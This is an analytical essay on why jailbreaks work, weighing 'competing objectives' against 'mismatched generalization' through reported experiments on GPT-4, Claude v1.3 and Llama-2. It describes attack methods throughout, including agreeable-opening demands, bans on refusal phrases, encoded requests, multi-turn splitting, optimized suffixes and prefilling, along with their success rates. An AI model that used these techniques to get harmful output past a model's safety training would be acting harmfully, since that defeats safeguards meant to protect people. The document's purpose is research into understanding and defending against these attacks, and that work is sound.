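# Whether jailbreaks blamed on competing objectives are really gaps in safety training

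## Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is a rewritten request that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. For example, a chatbot that refuses a plain request for help with a crime will sometimes comply when the request is surrounded by extra instructions or written in an unusual script. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have been training models to resist the known ones ever since, but new ones keep appearing.

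Most research on the subject uses two explanations that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives, in which the model's training to be helpful and to produce plausible continuations of text outweighs its training to be harmless. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to a kind of prompt that its harmlessness training does not cover.

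These two causes may really be one. The reduction thesis, as we may call it, is that every jailbreak by competing objectives is a case of mismatched generalization, because models put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness only on prompts that harmlessness training failed to cover. If so, broader harmlessness training could in principle prevent all of these jailbreaks. Otherwise, some will keep working no matter how much data developers add. Judging between the two explanations takes some knowledge of how developers make a chat model, since both are claims about training.

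### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a plant-breeding treaty and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through the later stages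 of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model with the same next-token method, but on requests paired with good answers, so that the most likely continuation of a question becomes an answer to it. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained the model on roughly 13,000 prompts, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

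Preference training then teaches the model which of several possible answers people like better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. On these rankings they trained a reward model, a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. They fitted the numbers so that the gap between two scores predicts the contractors' choice:

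P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. If two responses have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to pick either one, and if one scores two points higher, the labeler would pick it about 88% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Laboratories now add another round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as Lambert describes, but preference training is still the stage that shapes the model's tone and behavior.

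This recipe does not yet train a model to refuse. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, came from other work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two separate sets of preferences. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary writing and question-answering tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the worse of the two.

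The two sets conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if a flat refusal is a poor answer to most requests and a good answer to a few. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this, and the resulting reward model preferred helpful answers in general and polite refusals when the request was harmful. Bai and colleagues discussed the conflict under the heading of competing objectives a year before the phrase was used to explain jailbreaks, and they meant a difficulty in training one model to do two things. The mixture did work on ordinary requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, describes the model trained on both sets as significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

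OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more fine-grained method. OpenAI added safety-relevant prompts to the preference training and had GPT-4 itself grade the outputs against a written rubric. The grader classified each output as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style such as rambling, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusing harmful prompts and not refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be safe. The second reward guards against over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (an early GPT-4 had declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. Some jailbreaks rely on the reward for not refusing.

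### The definitions

Wei and colleagues described a jailbreak as replacing a prompt P, which the model refuses, with a modified prompt P′ to try to get an answer to P. They assumed that the attacker used an ordinary chat interface and could not see the model's parameters or training data, or edit the developer's standing instructions. They then asked what in a model's development would allow P′ to succeed.

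Wei and colleagues argue that objectives compete because developers train one model for language modelling, instruction following and safety. A prompt exploits this conflict when it forces the model to choose between the forbidden answer and a response that the other two kinds of training heavily penalize. The simplest such prompt asks the model to begin with cheerful agreement before it answers a harmful question. They think this works in two steps. First, the model complies with the request for a friendly opening, because the request is harmless on its own and preference training has penalized refusing harmless requests. Second, because refusals rarely follow such an opening in the pretraining text, the most likely continuation is the harmful answer.

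A related type of jailbreak sets style rules that exclude the usual phrases of refusal. Training to follow instructions plays a larger role here. It makes the tokens that normally start a refusal less likely, so the response begins some other way, and the model's tendency to continue text plausibly produces the rest. Both types work by changing the first few words of the response.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than harmlessness training, so a model picks up abilities that no safety example touched. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a request in an encoding that mechanically turns ordinary letters into what looks like gibberish. A large model has seen enough of the encoding in pretraining to read it and follow instructions in it, but the safety data very likely included no encoded requests. On this account, the model answers because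 nothing in its training connects prompts that look like this with refusing, so no competing objective has to overcome a tendency to refuse.

### What they tested

The experiment tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each prompt unmodified, on three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For the main set, Wei and colleagues hand-picked 32 harmful prompts. They took 16 from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and adapted 16 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke its models. They chose these because the developers had judged the requests harmful and had used such examples to inform the safety training. To check the best attacks on a larger set, they had GPT-4 generate 500 candidate prompts, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer straight away, which left 317. They did not look at this held-out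 set until they had collected the data.

They labelled every output by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer to the original question, or unclear. They used "unclear" when the model misunderstood or went off topic. They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy. Hand labelling made sense because many outputs were encoded and garbled, but it meant that the people who built the attacks also judged whether the attacks had worked.

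The most informative runs were the ablations, in which Wei and colleagues changed one ingredient of an attack and kept the others the same. The table gives the attack success rate of each type of jailbreak on GPT-4, which is the share of harmful requests the model answered. The counts are these shares multiplied by 32, the number of prompts.

| Type of request | Attack success rate | Prompts answered |
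|---|---|---|
| Answer must open agreeably | 0.22 | 7 |
| Answer must open with a neutral greeting | 0.06 | 2 |
| Rules exclude phrases of refusal | 0.25 | 8 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0.00 | 0 |
| Request and answer both encoded | 0.34 | 11 |
| Only the request encoded | 0.09 | 3 |
| Only the answer encoded | 0.06 | 2 |

For comparison, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unmodified prompts. Demanding a greeting therefore barely helped the attacker, while demanding an agreeable opening helped somewhat. Inverting the rules against refusal phrases, so that they invited apologies and disclaimers, removed the effect. The evidence on refusal phrases is stronger than the evidence on openings, where the two demands differed by only five prompts.

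Wei and colleagues queried GPT-4 in late April and early May 2023, and OpenAI shut off the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models. The figures therefore shouldn't be taken as rates for current systems, but the comparisons within each pair are still useful because they bear on why an attack works.

The ablations only partly answer this question. In one pair, both prompts add an odd instruction about how to begin the reply to a harmful request, one asking for an agreeable opening and the other for a greeting. Presumably neither instruction was common in the harmlessness data, yet GPT-4 refused nearly every request when told to begin with a greeting. An unfamiliar instruction was therefore not enough to make the jailbreak work, and the content of the opening made some difference, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. But the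 ablation doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have refused the agreeable version too if its training had included many harmful requests with instructions like that. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of any model they tested, and they described their confirmation of both hypotheses as indirect.

### Different roots

They nonetheless concluded that the root of competing objectives is likely "the optimization objective rather than the dataset or model size". Their example is the objective of InstructGPT, which they took GPT-4 to be based on. Besides the reward, that objective includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model and, in the variant OpenAI preferred, a term for continuing to predict pretraining text well. They argued that these terms make training trade safety against pretraining even while it teaches safety, and that there will always be some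 prompts for which this trade goes against safety. They added that the same principles of attack had worked on GPT-3 and still worked on GPT-4, even if particular prompts needed changing. They suggested building human values into pretraining itself, instead of pretraining first and correcting the model afterwards.

Wei and colleagues attributed mismatched generalization to a different cause, which is that pretraining is broader than safety training. Scale alone does not help here either, but for a different reason: a larger model gains new abilities that safety training may not cover. The encoding attack shows this across two generations of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear outputs for 91% of the encoded requests and failed to answer a harmless encoded question about unicorns, which suggests that it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, and answered 11 of the 32 harmful requests.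 The remedy in this case is to extend safety training to the new abilities. Wei and colleagues also called for "safety-capability parity", in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they guard, because a filter that cannot read an encoding cannot flag what someone writes in it.

The reduction thesis holds that competing-objectives jailbreaks are caused by the dataset, which Wei and colleagues rejected. Their arguments don't settle the matter. InstructGPT's objective has no separate term for harmlessness, which can enter only through the reward model, and its developers put helpfulness first when they collected the preferences. The formula shows that a trade-off exists, but how it comes out on a given prompt depends on what the reward model learned from its data. The survival of the same attack principles from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also weak evidence against the thesis, because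 two models from one company could easily share the same omissions in their training data.

### Attacks that fit both descriptions

The two categories overlap even in *Jailbroken*. The encoding attack is the paper's clearest example of mismatched generalization, yet encoding the request alone got only 3 of 32 prompts answered. That number rose to 11 when the attacker also asked for an encoded answer, which is more than the combined total from using each half of the attack separately. Unfamiliar input does not explain the increase, since the request was encoded in both cases. Wei and colleagues suggested that once a response begins in encoded characters, those characters steer the rest away from refusal, much as an agreeable opening does. The attack's strength therefore seems to come largely from the mechanism they had classified under competing objectives. They also reported that the encoded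 request matters more than the encoded answer, but on GPT-4 that ranking rests on a difference of one prompt.

Their treatment of output formats has the same problem. They list demands about the style of an answer among the attacks by competing objectives, reasoning that a model's professionally worded refusals do not fit the imposed style. A few paragraphs later they list demands for an unusual output format under mismatched generalization, reasoning that safety training never covered such formats. One attack they tested as a style demand belongs in both lists, because it asks for the answer in a structured data format, which is their own example of an unusual output format. The most effective attack combined an agreeable opening, rules against refusal phrases, an encoding and several demands about style and format. It succeeded with GPT-4 on 94% of the curated prompts and 93% of the held-out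 ones.

Later papers still use the distinction. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) credits it to Wei and colleagues and refers to a large literature that has since targeted both failure modes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two types, with the agreeable opening and the encoding as its examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the competition as one between being helpful and being safe, leaving out the pull of pretraining, which was half of the original explanation of the agreeable opening. It also treats combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalization, arguing that a model may withstand each technique separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training didn't cover the combination. In Wei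 and colleagues' account, the strongest combinations drew on both failure modes.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) describes an attack that fits both explanations. The attack spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Competing objectives could explain why it works, because the model's helpfulness includes following a user's instructions from one turn to the next. Mismatched generalization could also explain it, because safety data contained few conversations of that kind and the people who probe models for weaknesses usually stayed within a single topic. Both explanations can be true of the same response, but they don't establish whether the model would still follow the instructions if its safety training had contained thousands of such conversations.

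## The argument that every conflict is a gap in coverage

No published work seems to argue outright that jailbreaks blamed on competing objectives are all really gaps in safety training, so the argument below is a reconstruction. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* comes closest. It lists appeals to a legitimate purpose under competing objectives, but when an attack containing such an appeal succeeds, the paper counts that as support for mismatched generalization, without explaining why that label should replace competing objectives.

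### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A jailbreak succeeds on a prompt only if, on that prompt, the training that favours answering outweighs the training that favours refusing.
2. If harmlessness training had covered the prompt, refusing would have won.
3. Therefore, harmlessness training did not cover any prompt on which a jailbreak succeeds.

Mismatched generalization also requires that the model's abilities extend to the prompt. Every successful jailbreak meets this condition, because the model understood the request well enough to answer it. The reduction thesis then follows.

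Some notation makes the premises easier to compare. Let h(x) be the pull towards answering prompt x, from helpfulness and language modelling together, and let s(x) be the pull towards refusing it. Suppose that the two combine in the same way as the scores in a reward model:

P(model answers x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h(x) − s(x))))

By the first premise, a jailbreak works when h(x) is greater than s(x). By the second, s(x) is greater than h(x) on every prompt that harmlessness training covered. A prompt can't satisfy both conditions, so every successful jailbreak lies outside coverage. Real models choose one token at a time, and representing each pull as a single number is a simplification, but the argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

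On a plain harmful request, s is larger than h and GPT-4 refuses. On Wei and colleagues' account, demanding an agreeable opening raises h through both helpfulness training and language modelling. This was enough to make GPT-4 comply with 7 of their 32 requests. A defender of the reduction thesis can accept all of this and argue that if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse many harmful requests that demanded such an opening, s would have risen on those prompts too and GPT-4 would have refused. On this view, the conflict was real, but GPT-4 complied only because nobody had trained it for that case.

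GPT-4 refused all of the other 25 requests, even though they carried the same instruction. If the defender attributes the seven answers to the instruction's unfamiliarity, they also have to explain why it made no difference to the rest. Perhaps harmlessness training covered some of the underlying requests more densely than others, but that is a fact about the requests, and the argument was supposed to be about the instruction. A believer in competing objectives can explain the results more easily by saying that the instruction added roughly the same amount to h each time, and that this exceeded s only where the tendency to refuse was already weak.

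### Two senses of coverage

The argument depends on what it means for training to cover a prompt, which can be understood in two ways. A prompt has data coverage if prompts of its kind were in the harmlessness training data or in the distribution that developers drew the data from. It has outcome coverage if the trained model refuses it, whatever was in the data.

Wei and colleagues define mismatched generalization by both its outcome and the safety data. Their abstract describes it as a failure of safety training to generalize to a domain, while their introduction describes inputs that fall outside the distribution of the safety data. Later definitions mostly concern data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refers to unsafe content that is absent from the alignment dataset, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold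 Trajectory Kinetics* refers to inputs that safety alignment covered poorly.

If "covered" means outcome coverage, the second premise becomes true by definition: if the model refuses the prompt, then refusing wins. The conclusion is then that every successful jailbreak uses a prompt the model did not refuse. Nobody disputes this, and it gives no reason to think more data would help.

If "coverage" means data coverage, the second premise is an empirical claim that could be false. Training on refusals makes refusing more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that s exceeds h on every prompt of the kind that developers trained on. The reward model might score some harmful answers above refusals, for instance because very similar requests appear in the helpfulness data. Training might also stop too early, or a penalty for changing the model might limit its effect. If the model still answers even one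 kind of prompt that appeared in the data with refusals, the premise as stated is false.

A model can also refuse requests that its safety data doesn't cover. GPT-4, for example, refused some harmful requests despite their unfamiliar demand for a greeting. A gap in the data is therefore not sufficient for a jailbreak, though it may be necessary.

A successful jailbreak shows a gap in outcome coverage, but not necessarily in data coverage. The two are easy to confuse. Someone sees a jailbreak work, infers that training didn't cover it, and concludes that more data would have prevented it. That conclusion follows only if the training data had a gap, which a researcher has to establish by examining the data, not from the jailbreak's success. For closed models like GPT-4, nobody outside the companies that train them can do this.

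### Three strengths of the thesis

Even with data coverage settled as the meaning, "conflicts are really gaps" can express three claims:

- The classifying claim: every case of competing objectives is also a case in which harmlessness training left a gap.
- The explanatory claim: the gap does all the explaining, so that mentioning competing objectives adds nothing.
- The remedial claim: closing the gap is enough to stop the attack.

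One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a developer checks every successful jailbreak and finds that none of the wrappings was in the safety data. That would establish the classifying claim. But if the developer then adds the wrappings to the data and the model still answers, the remedial claim is false. If more data does stop every known attack, the remedial claim is true, but the explanatory claim is still false if a strong pull towards answering was a large part of why those attacks used to work.

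If coverage means data coverage, the second premise of the numbered argument is the remedial claim, that training on a prompt would have produced a refusal. The conclusion is only the classifying claim. So anyone who uses the argument to show that conflicts are a kind of gap must already believe that closing gaps works, which is what developers most want to know. The explanatory claim doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. It would be true only if differences in h played no part in which prompts get through, and the comparison between the greeting and the agreeable opening suggests that they do play a part.

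The remedial claim has some support for individual types of attack. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, though other types still worked. Millière (2025) reports in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that two well-known attacks had similarly stopped working on ChatGPT, because developers can train against an attack once they have seen it. He regards this as an endless game, since attackers keep inventing new ones. The remedial claim could therefore be true of each individual attack without helping to produce a model that resists all of them, because developers can only add data for the kinds of prompt they think of.

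*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) directly disputes the explanatory claim, concluding that jailbreaks succeed "not merely due to safety training failing to generalize out-of-distribution" but because of a deeper flaw in how models represent prompts internally. Its evidence is that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another when the jailbreak was strong and when the two models had similar internal representations. This seems to me to fall short of the conclusion, because models with similar representations may well have had similar training data, and would then share the same gaps. The finding also gives little support to competing objectives, since a flaw in representation is a third explanation.

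### Which class of prompts?

Data coverage requires prompts "of the relevant kind" in the training data, but every prompt belongs to many kinds. A harmful request with an agreeable opening is a request about a particular crime, a harmful request in English, a prompt with an instruction about style, and a string of characters that perhaps no one has typed before. Whether training covered it depends on which description we use.

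The thesis is interesting only if the class falls between two extremes. If the class is the exact text, harmlessness training covers almost nothing, and every newly written jailbreak automatically falls into a gap. If the class is all harmful requests, training covers every jailbreak, and the first one to succeed refutes the thesis.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, which is the information the prompt is about, and a query, which is the instruction wrapped around it. The paper assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query only affects how likely those answers are. A jailbreak keeps the harmful concept and changes the query. If the training data contained the concept with a plain query, and an attacker uses the same concept with a new one, the failure can accurately be described as inside coverage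 by concept or outside coverage by query.

What models learn doesn't fit neatly with either half. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared models trained on different kinds of safety data. One trained only on plain harmful requests did best on plain requests but improved only slightly against jailbreaks, as one would expect if the jailbreak's wrapping defined the class. But a model trained only on jailbreaks became much more resistant to jailbreaks than to plain requests, even though a jailbreak contains a harmful request.

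A workable rule has to sort prompts into covered and uncovered before anyone checks the model's answers. Defining the right class as whatever the model generalizes over is circular, because we can only find that out by seeing which prompts the model refuses, which is outcome coverage again. There are several other candidates.

One way to define coverage is by the request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but the surface form of the prompt makes the model less likely to refuse. Invariance is a sensible aim for training, but defining coverage by the request alone is too broad. All 32 of Wei and colleagues' requests would count as covered, however an attacker disguised them, because developers had already used such examples in training.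 The encoded versions would count too, so they could no longer serve as the clearest example of mismatched generalization.

Judging coverage by the type of attack better fits the behaviour of some defences. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tested a method that pushes a model towards refusing by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. The tests used six types of jailbreak. When the method's training data included three of them, the model's average score on the other three was 29.58 on a scale of harmful compliance where lower is safer. When the training data included all six, the scores on those three fell to between 6.75 and 7.77. Protection was therefore mostly limited to the types in the training data. This defence is added to a finished model, so it is only an analogy for harmlessness training. Researchers also usually name a type of attack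 after discovering that it works, and a defender of the thesis could dismiss any counterexample by declaring it a new type.

*Steering Beyond the Support* also suggests a less arbitrary measure. It describes the failure as occurring in regions of activation space where the defence has learned no correction. A researcher could measure how far a new prompt's activations lie from those of the training prompts, using a cutoff set in advance. This would be best done in the reference model, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, because harmlessness training itself changes the activations. The measurement wouldn't depend on whether the final model refuses, but it would depend on the choice of distance metric, and two reasonable metrics could classify the same prompt differently.

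The cleanest rule for deciding whether training covers a prompt uses the procedure that produced the training prompts. Suppose developers generate many harmful requests in one jailbreak format, set some aside at random, and train on the rest. Under this rule, training covers the prompts they set aside, whether or not the model refuses them. The consistency-training experiment comes close to this, since it trained on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbroken versions and tested on 100 different requests from the same benchmark in the same format. A jailbreak that succeeds on such a test set is hard to blame on missing training data.

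This rule works only where someone knows how the training data was produced, and it counts a wrapping as uncovered if the developers never generated it, even if it closely resembles one they did. But it lets an experiment test the second premise. That premise also needs to be weakened, since no finite training run gets every case right. A fair version is that jailbreaks in the covered class should succeed no more often than plain harmful requests do.

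### The reverse reduction

A defender of competing objectives can reverse this argument. A gap in harmlessness training leads to a harmful answer only if something else in the model's training favours answering. For example, presumably neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo had been trained to refuse the encoded requests, but only GPT-4 could read them well enough to have an instruction to follow. In the notation above, GPT-4's s(x) was close to zero and its h(x) was not. Every gap case is therefore also a conflict case, in which helpfulness training determines the response because harmlessness training has no effect.

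Some will object that, under Wei and colleagues' definition, a prompt creates a conflict only if it forces a choice between two objectives. An encoded request arguably does this too, because ignoring an instruction the model can read goes against its instruction tuning in any script. But if that counts, nearly every harmful request is a conflict, including the plain ones that models refuse, and the term no longer identifies anything specific to jailbreaks. The reduction thesis had the same problem with outcome coverage.

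Millière treats conflict as the more basic cause for a different reason. He argues that putting a harmful request inside a far-fetched story is generally not enough to make an attack work. The story makes the request unlike most harmful prompts, but in his view this "merely facilitates" exploiting a conflict between norms, which ultimately causes the failure. He adds that some of these conflicts would remain even if the user's story were true, as when a harmful answer would serve a real educational need. A model that was better at judging which stories are plausible would still face them.

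If Millière is right about the stories, this shows that unfamiliarity is not sufficient for failure, but it doesn't show that conflict is sufficient. He himself says that preference training handles prompts that are well represented in its data, and that the failures occur in contexts outside that distribution. If conflicts lead to failures only in those contexts, the classifying claim is true and he disputes only the explanatory claim.

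The two reductions describe the same inequality, as when one engineer blames a bridge's collapse on the weight of a lorry and another blames the weakness of the bridge. Whether a model answers depends only on the difference between h(x) and s(x), so adding the same amount to both would not change its behaviour. A list of which jailbreaks worked therefore can't distinguish a strong pull that overcame strong resistance from a weak pull that met almost none.

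This symmetry defeats the reduction thesis's explanatory claim, because if every conflict is a gap and every gap is a conflict, neither description is more basic than the other. The other two claims, that every conflict case is a gap case and that closing the gap stops the attack, can still be true whatever role the conflict plays.

Which description is more informative depends on what is being compared. If the question is why GPT-4 answered when told to open its reply agreeably but refused when told to open with a greeting, the model and its training are the same in both cases. Assuming that neither instruction was in the safety data, the difference lies in how strongly each prompt favours an answer. If the question is why GPT-4 answered when a differently trained GPT-4 would have refused, the prompt is the same and the difference lies in the training data. Developers have good reason to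 ask the second question, because they can add refusals to the training data but can't remove helpfulness without ruining the product. This practical reason to focus on gaps isn't evidence that jailbreaks are really gaps.

### What each view predicts

A model's behaviour shows only the difference between the two pulls, so testing the views requires changing one pull at a time. A developer can vary the coverage of the harmlessness data while keeping the training objective fixed, or do the reverse.

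| Change in training | Prediction if gaps do all the explaining | Prediction if conflict does part of it |
|---|---|---|
| More coverage, same objective | Attack success in the covered class falls to the rate for plain requests, however hard a prompt pushes towards answering | Attack success falls, but some remains, and more of it where a prompt pushes harder |
| Different objective, same coverage | Attack success stays about the same | Attack success moves with the weight that the objective gives to helpfulness or to staying near the reference model |

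Both views predict that more coverage will reduce successful attacks, so a reduction alone doesn't show which view is right. To tell them apart, researchers need to check whether some attacks in the covered class still work, and whether those are the ones that set the model's other objectives most strongly against safety.

It is hard to vary the coverage of safety training without also varying its strength. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes an experiment that held the helpfulness data at about 0.9 million examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million, or about a tenth of the mixture. The formula for the objective stayed the same, but adding safety examples strengthens the model's overall tendency to refuse as well as extending it to new kinds of prompt. A cleaner design would keep the number of safety examples constant and replace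 plain requests with ones wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

Su and colleagues came close to the opposite experiment. They kept the preference data the same and changed the KL penalty, the term in the objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. For harmful prompts only, they computed the reference model's probabilities with a safety reminder at the start of the prompt, so that the penalty held the model near a more cautious target. Averaged over plain requests and ten types of attack, the success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on one benchmark and from 28.40% to 20.89% on another, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

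These gains are modest, but if the explanatory claim were right, there would be none. A defender of the claim might reply that the new objective added information, since Su and colleagues had another model label which prompts were harmful. The labels do seem to have mattered, because adding the reminder to every prompt made the model less safe. So although the experiment kept the examples the same, the model could learn somewhat more from them under the new objective.

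In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) separately varied two components of Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that uses one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Safe-RLHF maximizes reward − λ(cost − d), where d is the permitted level of harm and λ is a weight that training keeps adjusting. Pandit and colleagues fixed λ and penalized the model only when the average cost exceeded d, by maximizing reward − λ·max(cost − d, 0). They also built a new cost model from examples labelled safe or unsafe, whereas the old one had learned partly from comparisons between responses. Human raters then judged one response to each of 200 jailbreak prompts.

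With both old components, 57.0% of responses were safe. The new objective alone raised this to 67.5%, the new cost model alone to 71.0%, and the two together to 91.5%. If the separate gains had added up, the total would have been 81.5%, so each change seems to have helped more when combined with the other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only coverage matters. However, the new cost model is a rough proxy for coverage, because it differs from the old one in how it learns as well as in its data. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) makes the two views even harder to separate, because its method adds both refusals to half-finished harmful answers and a separate objective for unlearning harmful knowledge.

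Developers can also strengthen the pull towards answering without changing the earlier safety data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took instruction-tuned models and trained them further on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Although no one had removed any safety examples, refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points in models with ordinary web text in the last stretch of pretraining, and by 6.8 points in models with safety material there. The prompts were mostly direct requests, though, and a defender of the reduction thesis could say that the final round of training had its own gap if it contained too few harmful requests to maintain refusals.

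None of these three experiments fixed in advance which of its test prompts the harmlessness data covered, so their results count against the explanatory claim but do not refute the other two. Refuting those would take a jailbreak that still works on prompts drawn from the same source as those developers trained the model to refuse.

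## What happens when safety training covers more

Several research groups have come close to running this test. They took attacks usually blamed on competing objectives, trained a model on the kind of examples its earlier safety training seemed to lack, and retested the attacks. Most of the attacks then failed far more often, which is the best evidence for the view that these jailbreaks are really gaps in safety training.

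### How far into a response safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first measured which parts of a response safety training changes. They used two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and compared each base model with its chat version. For 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers. They then fed each answer to both versions of a model, token by token, and computed how far apart the two versions' predictions were at each position k:

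D(k) = KL( chat model's next-token probabilities ‖ base model's next-token probabilities ), given the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment, meaning safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

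A shallowly aligned model can still look safe, because the first words of a refusal largely determine the rest. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the 330 instructions. When Qi and colleagues gave the base model an apologetic opening to continue, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. Language modelling therefore favours continuing whatever the response has begun, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer.

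A model that refuses harmful requests can still comply under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the response and lets the model continue. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. The Llama chat model refused nearly every harmful request without prefilling, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when given the first forty.

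In prefilling, the attacker writes the agreeable opening of the model's response directly. This isolates the second step in Wei and colleagues' explanation of why such openings work, which is that pretraining makes a harmful continuation more likely. Prefilling is not strictly a jailbreak, since it leaves the request unchanged.

### Training on responses that begin badly

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama chat model further on 256 "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that breaks off the answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew k at random between 1 and 100. To keep the model's other behaviour stable, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses. The training minimized

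0.2 × E[ −log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

where π is the model's probability, x a harmful request, h the harmful answer, r the refusal, and x′ and y′ a harmless instruction and its response. The first term addresses a loophole in ordinary safety training. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push the product close to zero through the first factor alone and leave the second close to one. Recovery examples push down the second factor.

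| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

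An optimized suffix is a string that a search algorithm finds and attaches to the request, usually to make the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The sampling attack leaves the request unchanged and alters how randomly the model picks its tokens. All three attacks now succeeded less often, and the chat model diverged from the base model much further into a harmful answer. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

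This supports the reduction thesis because prefilling looked like a clear case of language modelling overriding safety training. If pretraining made it too hard for a model to turn back from a harmful opening, 256 examples should not have been enough to teach it to do so. Qi and colleagues removed none of the model's pretraining, so in the previous section's notation, h was presumably about as large as before, and s rose at positions where it had been close to zero.

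The defender has to adjust what counts as covered. The requests were ordinary harmful ones, of a kind Meta had presumably trained on, but the data lacked examples of those requests followed by half of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that human writers would be unlikely to write such examples and that a model that always refuses would never generate them. Coverage must therefore apply to everything before the next token, including the response so far. I think this adjustment is fair because one can check coverage against the data without looking at the trained model's behaviour. But it also means that a model can fail on a prompt its training covered if something disturbs the first few words of its response.

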